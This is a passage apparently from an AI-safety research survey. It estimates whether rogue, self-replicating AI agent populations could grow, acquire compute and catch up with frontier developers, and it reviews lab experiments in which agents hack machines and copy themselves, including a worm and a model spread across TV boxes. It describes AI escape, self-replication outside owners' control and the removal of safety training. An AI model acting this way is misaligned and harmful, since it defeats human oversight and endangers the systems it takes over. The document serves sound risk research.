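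Recruitment is also limited by the number of agents available to recruit, and recruits can change back. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses an epidemiological model in which a misbehaving agent can return to normal but doesn't become immune. The model's version of R changes with limited capacity and repeated contact between agents, so each deployment needs its own estimate. The chance that an agent misbehaves in a one-step test isn't enough to calculate R.

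The ceiling can also move as agents improve. In the example with rising losses, if 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the population would level off near 12,700 instead of 7,400. A population can also improve without any agent changing, if the mix of agents changes. Crawley and Tanaka hold that mix fixed. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives an example with two types of agent, one of which leaves twice as many descendants and is far more likely to produce unauthorised copies. If the riskier type starts as 10% of the population, it makes up 18% after one generation and 31% after two, and the population's average risk nearly triples. If the riskier type reproduced more slowly than the other, it would become rarer.

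### Whether larger groups succeed more often

The critical size exists only if p(N) rises with N, and researchers have tested whether it does on other tasks. The largest experiment is *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study in which agents rebuilt existing software from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no central manager, so they claimed pieces of work, shared findings and merged their results themselves. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' passed 51% and 1,024 agents' passed 55%. Across five programs, the average score rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128.

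Putting these scores into the formula for p(N) gives a β of about 0.06 for pandoc and 0.03 for the average of the five programs, close to the values in the table above. This agreement is encouraging for the model, but the scores measure the share of tests passed, so a half-finished program earns partial credit. They don't measure the chance that a break-in works, which is all-or-nothing because a half-finished copy of an agent adds nothing to the population.

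The evidence on hacking is thinner. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working attack for a known software flaw. In the main results table, one agent scored 71.2% and the default group of four scored 74.3%. The estimates of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. Each estimate rests on three points, and OpenAI did not report the number of trials or the margin of error. The same method gave values from 0.113 to 0.328 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. With the BrowseComp values, the critical size in the main example would be between about 23 and 45 agents. A break-in that depends mainly on searching for exposed passwords might therefore have a much lower threshold than one that requires writing new attacks.

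Other studies have found that adding agents can worsen performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same amount of computing. The best team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicted in 94% of validation cases whether teamwork would help.

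These results don't refute the model, because its main example starts from a 10% success rate, well below 45%, where teams have more to gain. *PACE* (2026) adds that scores can't rise above 100%, so improvements shrink near the top whatever the agents do, and that gains credited to teamwork may come from the extra computing that additional agents use. The second point matters less for a rogue population, where every new member brings its own computing power, than for a software company, which could give the same computing to one agent. Kim and colleagues' planning result is a bigger problem for the model, because installing a copy is also a sequence of dependent steps. Having many agents might help a population find a way in but not help it install the copy.

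Crawley and Tanaka tested what happens if teamwork becomes less efficient at large sizes, using the values from their main example. They considered three cases:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,700.
- If useful work stops increasing, with the levelling-off set to begin at around 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550. But no population can grow at all if β is below about 0.026.
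- If extra agents get in each other's way, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents. No population can grow if β is below about 0.033.

Two of the five values of β from the hacking test are below 0.033, and one is below 0.026. The last case also has a ceiling even if defenders do nothing, but only if the agents can't avoid the congestion. If some of them could stand idle or form separate groups, useful work would level off instead of falling.

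Experiments in Tanaka's own laboratory found such a decline. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that beyond a certain number, agents split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the same research, gives 16 as the best number. A rogue population doesn't have to agree on anything, though, since one agent that finds a way into a system can tell the rest.

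An AI's discovery helps the rest of its population only if it shares what it learned. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks where they could help others at no loss to themselves and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible joint result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information for no gain. Small incentives for sharing removed much of the problem, so poor cooperation may be a temporary obstacle. Still, the results show that the assumption that AIs pool their discoveries can fail, and that more capable models don't always cooperate better.

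### What nobody has measured

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say it isn't meant to predict real populations precisely. None of the tests above measured the chance that a group of agents would add a working member outside its owner's control. Laboratory tests of self-copying come closer to measuring it, but Air and colleagues point out that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that agents released by a person don't, so success rates from these tests are probably too high to use as q for rogue agents.

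Crawley and Tanaka want developers to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and record how the success rate changes. These tests could provide estimates of p(N) and perhaps κ, if the environment contains realistic machines to take over. They would be much less useful for estimating the loss rate μ, which matters most to the nuisance outcome, because μ depends on how quickly real companies notice stolen computing power, how long stolen credentials last and whether anyone keeps looking for the remaining agents.

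## Calculations of whether a population could catch up with the leading developers

A population can grow in number without its agents becoming more capable. Its absolute capability is what its agents can do, such as breaking into a company network of a certain size. Its relative capability is how they compare with the best current models. Absolute capability can rise while relative capability falls, if the agents improve but the leading models improve faster.

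Whether absolute or relative capability matters depends on the opponent. A hospital server unpatched since 2019 is equally easy to break into whether or not better models exist elsewhere. Relative capability matters when the opponents also use AI, for example when a frontier model is used to defend the network or when lawful companies use AI to compete for the same work.

A population could become more capable by training its own model, switching to newer open-weight models, obtaining stolen weights, using commercial models through an API, or improving the model it already has. Only training its own model could put it ahead of everyone else, and that is by far the most expensive route.

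### The cost of training a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the company xAI used about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, a 2025 model and the largest run in its records. In its cost formula, Epoch AI gives one H100 chip a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. Chips fall well short of their peak in training because they often wait for data, so about 35% of it, or 3.5×10^14, is a reasonable figure for useful work. Ten thousand H100s would then do 3.5×10^18 useful operations a second, and the run would take

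5×10^26 ÷ 3.5×10^18 ≈ 1.4×10^8 seconds,

which is about four and a half years.

Epoch AI also estimates the chip time directly, at 246 million H100-hours, which would take 10,000 chips 2.8 years. The two answers differ because the direct estimate implies that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak speed. Epoch AI warns that it relied on vague public statements from xAI, so the range between the two answers is more trustworthy than either one.

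Ten thousand chips is also the scale above which METR's researchers reportedly considered a population dangerous. The table shows the effect of using more chips. Two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $2.50 to $4 each.

| H100-equivalent chips | What the number corresponds to | Time for a run of Grok 4's size | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | METR's reported danger level | 2.8 to 4.5 years | $220–350 million |
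| 60,000 | Enough to finish within nine months | 6 to 9 months | $1.3–2.1 billion |
| 160,000 | 1% of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025 | 2 to 3.5 months | $3.5–5.6 billion |
| 300,000 | One of the largest data centres at the end of 2025 | 5 to 8 weeks | $6.6–10.5 billion |

Renting the chips for the whole run costs between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion in every row, because a larger cluster costs more per hour but finishes sooner. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at $490 million, because it assumes rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents have since risen 40% and that customers are rushing to rent the available chips, so a population that wanted thousands of them would have to bid against AI companies with billions to spend.

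The 1% row is relevant to the sceptic's forecast that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's inference compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. A population with 1% of those in one well-connected place could train a model of Grok 4's size in a few months. The forecast concerns inference chips, which may be scattered and poorly connected, but a 1% limit doesn't by itself rule out a large training run. The world's stock also tripled during 2025, so the number of chips in a 1% share is growing.

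A run of several years would be a poor plan anyway, because training methods improve in the meantime. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. A population with 10,000 chips that starts training today finishes in 4.5 years. If it waits a year, the run takes only 1.5 years and it finishes after 2.5. It finishes soonest, in roughly 2.4 years, if it waits almost a year and a half and then trains for about eleven months. With a yearly improvement factor of g, the best run lasts 1/ln(g) years, however big the job is. Epoch AI similarly estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

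The computing power used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that growth continued for the 2.4 years the population would need to copy Grok 4, the leading training runs would by then be more than 40 times as large as the copy's.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers spend most of their computing on experiments rather than final training runs, and that this holds even for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two much smaller Chinese companies that can learn from the leaders. A population starting from nothing would also need computing for failed attempts.

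Ten thousand chips could train a useful model, though. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s could do in 13 days. But anybody can download R1 for free. Training makes sense for a population only if the result is better than the best published model, and better models are published every few months.

### Training over the internet

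These calculations assume that the chips are all in one place. A rogue population is more likely to have machines scattered over many networks, where ordinary training doesn't work because the chips have to exchange corrections to the model after every batch of text. Epoch AI assumes a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs some 235,000 of them, so it would last about 5,000 years.

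Engineers have found ways to cut this traffic. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent the others only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits each. This made each message 146 times smaller. Because messages went out only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

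The finished model was about as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came out in 2023 and was trained in a normal data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, which tests common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). This is the largest run of its kind so far. It took about 5×10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Each participant had to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and faster than H100s, and a worm won't find many of them in ordinary offices.

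*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on the kind of hardware a rogue population could more easily get. Some 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The system divided the model into seven stages, so no machine had to hold all of it. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, a tolerance that would help a population that constantly loses computers. In smaller tests, results suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the regular averaging of their weights.

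But the network was slow. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which the same rule converts to about 9×10^15 useful operations a second, as much as 25 H100s do in a data centre. It would have to be 400 times as productive to match 10,000 H100s, and even then would need 4.5 years to train Grok 4. The network also relied on a gatekeeper, run by the company Pluralis, that admitted each machine and checked its software. Rogue agents would have to run such a gatekeeper themselves and keep defenders from finding or infiltrating it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, but thinks competent operators might be able to hide them.

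The trend in internet-based training is more favourable to a rogue population than the current size of the runs. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that rate and the frontier's fivefold rate both held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen and uses two older networks to estimate a ceiling. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough power for a run of 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, about the size of the run behind GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes that internet-based training could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't catch the frontier this decade.

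Spreading training across separate groups of chips also wastes computing. With one of the main methods, using eight groups instead of one lowers the model's quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing would, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a sixfold loss with 10,000 groups. People also joined Folding@home and Bitcoin willingly, for a good cause or for payment, while a rogue population would have to hijack machines or pay their owners. Payment is at least possible, since Covenant-72B was trained on a blockchain network that rewards contributors and lets anyone join.

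### How far better methods help

How soon a small cluster could train a strong model depends mostly on how fast training methods improve, and disagreement about that rate causes most of the uncertainty in forecasts. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After one year, a training run that would have taken 10,000 chips 4.5 years would take them 1.5 years at the low rate and four weeks at the high rate.

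Better methods change the answer less for relative capability, because the leading developers use them too. A method that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing unchanged. *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help more at larger scale, so they favour whoever has the most chips. Outsiders also need time to copy what they haven't seen. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Anyone who copies a new training method then has to wait months for a training run to finish.

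### Switching to newer published models

A population can avoid all these costs by downloading a model that others have trained. It needs about a terabyte of storage, enough chips to run the model, and agents that can install it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in October 2025. The gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A LessWrong analysis found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones, so the true lag may be longer.

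For hacking, the gap is larger but seems to have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks against a whole network, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. A later comparison in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on hacking.

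The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, covers a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institutes estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 tasks that involved attacking the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs. The best models did so in about 20 tasks.

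A population that replaced GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3 would therefore have gained the ability to take over a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish, at least occasionally, but would still have been far behind the best models. The test network had no active defenders and set off no alarms, so a real company might defend itself better. But the safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting any part of the attack. Most safety measures for closed models, such as monitoring and banning users, depend on the developer controlling access, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

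Published models can also be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network using up to 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A population could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help when success depends on luck, but much less when the model reliably gets stuck at the same step.

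The main obstacle is hardware. The best open-weight models are too big for most of the machines that agents could break into, and a LessWrong commenter noted that self-hosting Kimi K3 is hard and expensive even for people who do it openly. Agents on ordinary computers would have to use smaller models, which lag further behind the frontier. However, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier's performance within a year.

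Companies may also stop publishing the models that a rogue AI population relies on. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Meta and Alibaba moving away from open releases and Baidu moving towards them. Such choices can depend on government strategy, chief executives' ideology and business incentives. If the releases stopped, the population would keep the latest model it had but lose its main source of improvement.

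### Stolen weights and commercial access

A rogue AI population would catch up with the leading developers in one step if it stole frontier weights, though each copy of a more capable model is likely to need more chips. To get the weights, the population would have to defeat the security of a company that knows how valuable they are, or find an insider to help.

If open models stay four to seven months behind the leading ones, a stolen model would also be better than what anyone can download for only about that long. After that, the population would be back where it would have been without the theft, unless it stole again. Those months could still matter a great deal if the stolen model was a large jump over its predecessors. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its measured lag doesn't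 predict how soon open models will match those jumps.

Agents can use a commercial model without its weights or the chips to run it, either by paying for access or by using somebody else's key. On AISI's figures, $85 buys a serious attempt to break into a small network with a model that was among the best in early 2026. These agents are then about as capable as any other customer. But the developer can refuse dangerous requests, close the account or keep its best models for selected customers.

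### Improving an existing model

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a better model's abilities. A developer trains a weaker model on a large number of the stronger model's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Four billion tokens is the number used in 40 full-length attempts at AISI's simulated network, although tokens a model writes cost more than tokens it reads.

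The gains from distillation depend on the size of the student model. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while its distilled models score 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a developer's computing go several times further across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range. Distillation saves much more computing for a narrow skill, which suits a population that needs only to break in, hide and copy itself, because it can give up general knowledge it doesn't use.

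Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 does so much worse than American models at hacking. Skills learned by trial and error over long tasks may also transfer poorly through examples. If so, a population would need its own practice environments and enough chips to run them.

Improving scaffolding takes very little computing power. One LessWrong commenter claimed that specialised scaffolding reliably gives a model the equivalent of about six months of progress. If that's right, a population using a published model with good scaffolding could match the best closed models with ordinary scaffolding. The commenter gave no evidence, and the leading developers also build good scaffolding.

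### Rank and ability

If published models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, a population that installs each new one will never catch up, but it will keep improving. By late 2027 it would have roughly the abilities that the best closed models have in spring 2027, including any ability to break into networks, steal from bank accounts or do paid work. Its lack of frontier compute would keep it behind the leading developers but barely slow the growth of its abilities.

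Some of those abilities are already valuable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI reports that for six Firefox releases in a row, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, perhaps with better models, but were still too slow because the fixes had to reach millions of computers.

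The lag gives defenders some time. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use it to repair systems before similar abilities become public. So the nuisance argument holds only for organisations that install the repairs during those months.

A population would need far more resources to improve its rank. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest one a year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5×10^27 operations. Finishing it in nine months would take a connected cluster of about 300,000 H100s and $5 billion to $8 billion in rent, not counting experiments, and the amount would keep rising. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about that size, and part of a second data centre. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A rogue population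 with that much money would be one of the largest customers in the chip market, and it would have to pass for a legitimate company for years.

Exceptional research ability could make up for some of the population's lack of money. A population with 10,000 chips would need training methods about 30 times as efficient to compete with a leading developer that has 300,000. That is three years of progress at the low estimate of 3-fold a year, or ten months at the high estimate of 60-fold. The population would also have to keep its methods secret, since its rivals could use them on far more hardware. The leading developers can also put many more copies of better models to work on the same research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more over the next few years and thinks it could widen the gap even if the difference in hardware stays the same.

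## Laboratory experiments on agents that copy themselves

A population that relies on published models has to keep installing them on machines it doesn't own. Since 2023, researchers have separately tested the skills this requires. In 2026 three teams tested most or all of the cycle, in which an agent gets into a computer, starts a model there and moves on to the next computer. These experiments measure how often copying succeeds and how long it takes. They provide much less evidence about how fast a population would lose its copies, because none of the targets had defenders.

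### From separate skills to a complete cycle

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware and keeping access to that hardware. The institute found that the best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep access to it. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute did not claim that a model that passed every test could replicate, because the chance of failure grows with each step in a sequence. A model that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time finishes all eight only 43% of the time.

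About a year later, Air and colleagues tested the complete cycle. In each run, an agent received a single instruction to break into a second computer, which hosted a deliberately flawed website, and set up a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. These are the results, leaving out runs in which the agent refused the task:

| Agent | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
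|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke in on every attempt, so the whole rise from 6% to 81% came from moving the files and getting the model to run. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but couldn't get the installed model to answer. Both steps are ordinary system administration, which developers train their models to do for customers, so it would be hard for a developer to hold this ability back while improving its models' other skills.

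The break-in rates are much less informative because each target had one easily exploited flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them.

The researchers had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because an agent that works through an API can't reach its own weights to copy them. Any further spread would depend on Qwen3.5-122B, whose success rate was 19%.

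Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, succeeded in copying itself 33% of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Small models are also improving without getting larger. Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in four of 31. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered this kind of trajectory the most newsworthy part of the study.

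Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. Refusals would do little to contain a population that runs on open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safety training by fine-tuning them.

### From one copy to thousands

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single run, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. In a larger set of tests against different targets, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

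A success rate of 6% could still be enough for a population to grow if it never ran out of similar targets. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy succeeds about once every 17 hours, and the population grows as long as copies last longer than that on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

Palisade's public simulator makes that assumption. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator uses the measured success rates and copying times and produces 13,000 copies of Opus in twelve hours, a doubling every 53 minutes. If each copy needed two H100 chips, as Qwen3.5-122B does, it would take about 20 hours at that rate for the copies to need every AI chip that was running in the world at the end of 2025. Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper limit and expects hardened defences to stop most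 attempts.

The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with suitable chips that are reachable over the internet and poorly protected, but they didn't test this step. The simulator therefore estimates the speed of growth without the constraint most likely to limit it.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected companies to notice 100 gigabytes of data crossing their networks every time an agent hacked a new machine. This objection is stronger for an ordinary office than for a company that runs AI models, where large transfers are routine. Companies that run AI models own most of the suitable chips, but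 they also have the most reason to watch them.

### A worm in a closed network

Guan and colleagues built a worm that partly gets around the shortage of chips. It installs a language model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Other infected machines run a lighter program that sends queries to the GPU machines, so the worm can use ordinary office computers and smart devices to reach more targets.

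The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, five of which represented computers with GPUs, and planted at least one known type of weakness in every machine. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip. They released one agent, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copying continued for up to seven generations. Individual attacks succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies tried again later. Once an attack succeeded, copying worked 88% of the time. That figure depends on installation tools that the researchers wrote after the model kept making errors on its own. A rogue agent would need to write or steal such tools only once, because its copies would inherit them.

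The number of infected machines rose by roughly the same amount each day at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. With exponential growth, the daily increase would have risen as each new copy sped up the spread. The network was too small to show whether the worm would accelerate in a larger one, because the list of targets shrank from the first day and only one agent attacked a machine at a time.

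Several features of the test made spreading easier than normal. Every machine could reach every other, none had antivirus software, and the worm's model ran on the laboratory's own GPUs during the main runs. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. They say the spreading times may therefore be shorter than they would be in practice. On the other hand, they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and newer models would make fewer errors.

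Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it. That is true of any one machine, but a defender who cleaned all five GPU machines at once would leave the other infected machines unable to plan an attack, unless the worm held chips elsewhere or stole access to a commercial model. Defenders might therefore contain such a worm by protecting a small part of a network.

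Defenders would also have more time than with older worms. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, WannaCry disrupted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Guan and colleagues expect this extra time to shrink as chips and models improve. Patching may also fail to keep up. On three additional machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training, the worm used published information about the flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

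Several times, the worm also changed its own code after a failed attempt. Such changes could provide the variation that selection needs, but they aren't necessarily improvements.

### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested whether an AI population could run without data-centre chips. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that William Zhou and Daniel Freeman connected 15 Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma4-26B on them. The model was too big for one box, so each box held two of its layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

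That is about 34,000 tokens a day, or 25,000 English words. If an agent writes 500 tokens to think through and issue each command, it can issue about 67 commands a day, one every 21 minutes. In a day it could install software, try passwords or write about a hundred short scam messages. It would be too slow to hold a live conversation with a victim or react to a technician cleaning one of its machines. UK AISI's simulated corporate attack allows up to 100 million tokens, which would take these machines eight years. Much of that is probably text the model reads, which may go faster, but even with a hundredfold speedup the attack would take a month.

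Many such groups together would have more computing power. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate for a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. Such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies, with at most the combined computing power of about 40 H100 GPUs. At the measured speed, the copies would write 4.5 billion tokens a day. They would be much better suited to fraud, which divides into small independent jobs, than to a long attack in which each step depends on the last.

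Anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $1 million a year. Even if they could exchange data instantly, they would take about 700 years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. A population confined to such hardware would therefore stay a nuisance in computing terms, however many copies it had. To become a greater threat, it would have to reach better hardware or use its agents' skills on valuable targets.

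Anthropic tested spreading separately, on eight virtual Android devices. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the spreading cycle. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 doesn't fit on a television box, so it worked from its own server and installed a much smaller Llama model on the devices. The result was one capable agent and eight weak installations, which is much less than nine capable agents. The devices also accepted commands without a login, and Anthropic calls its result an "upper bound on real-world success".

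The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic projects that a model small enough to run outside data centres could complete it by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. The gains of the small Qwen models in Palisade's tests make continued improvement believable, but the date is less certain because it rests on a test that left out the break-in. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* concludes that broad autonomous spread is not imminent.

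### Notes that later copies inherit

Anthropic had each generation of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. Volný reports that the model's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. This is the most interesting result for the growth argument because the weights stayed the same, so a population could improve this way without training.

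If setting up inference were the only step that could fail, a rise from 45% to 84% would let a population survive nearly twice the loss rate. But notes on configuring one kind of machine help with others of the same kind, and may not help with unfamiliar hardware or a better-defended network. The range from 61% to 84% also leaves open whether the gains continue or soon level off.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle on these devices. Setting up inference took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. For comparison, La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures showing that when internet providers quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days, and 74% disappeared even when nobody notified the owners.

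At a constant rate, losing 74% of boxes in two weeks means that each box has about a 9% chance of dropping out each day. A copy spread over 15 boxes would lose one every 17 hours on average, or every nine hours with quarantine, and each loss would remove two layers of the model. The copy would have to replace boxes faster than that while also making another copy. It could keep spare boxes, but then the same number of boxes would support fewer copies. Restarting a device was enough to remove Mirai, so software that survives a restart would last longer. Even so, these losses would make a large model spread over many boxes much easier to contain than a small one that fits on a single box.

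### Defended targets, longer runs, income and general ability

Success rates against defended targets could be far lower, but nobody has measured them. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, so other researchers could add monitoring and a security team, divide the network into sections, and rerun the experiment. This would also give a first estimate of the loss rate, which is as important to the growth equation as the success rate.

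The longest run lasted seven days, less than the median time companies take to notice an intruder. No experiment has followed a population for months as owners patch the flaws it used, replace old devices and share signs of it with each other. A population could do well for a week and die out in the second month, or it might persist on machines that nobody maintains. A week-long test would miss both outcomes.

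The agents didn't have to earn money because the researchers supplied the chips, machines and electricity. This omission matters mainly for populations that rent their hardware, since agents on hijacked machines have few bills. RepliBench tested whether agents could obtain computing power, but as a separate task, and it didn't compare a population's income with its costs.

The agents' general ability didn't improve in any of these experiments. The inherited notes made one model better at one task, and the installed copies were often weaker than the agents that installed them. According to the Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that a swarm of such replicators could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The experiments can't support or refute that figure, because the agents in them spread but attacked nothing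 of value.

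## Whether weaker agents without frontier compute could cause mass deaths

A rogue population doesn't have to catch up with the leading developers to kill people. A campaign that killed thousands would be a catastrophe even if the agents running it were a year behind the frontier.

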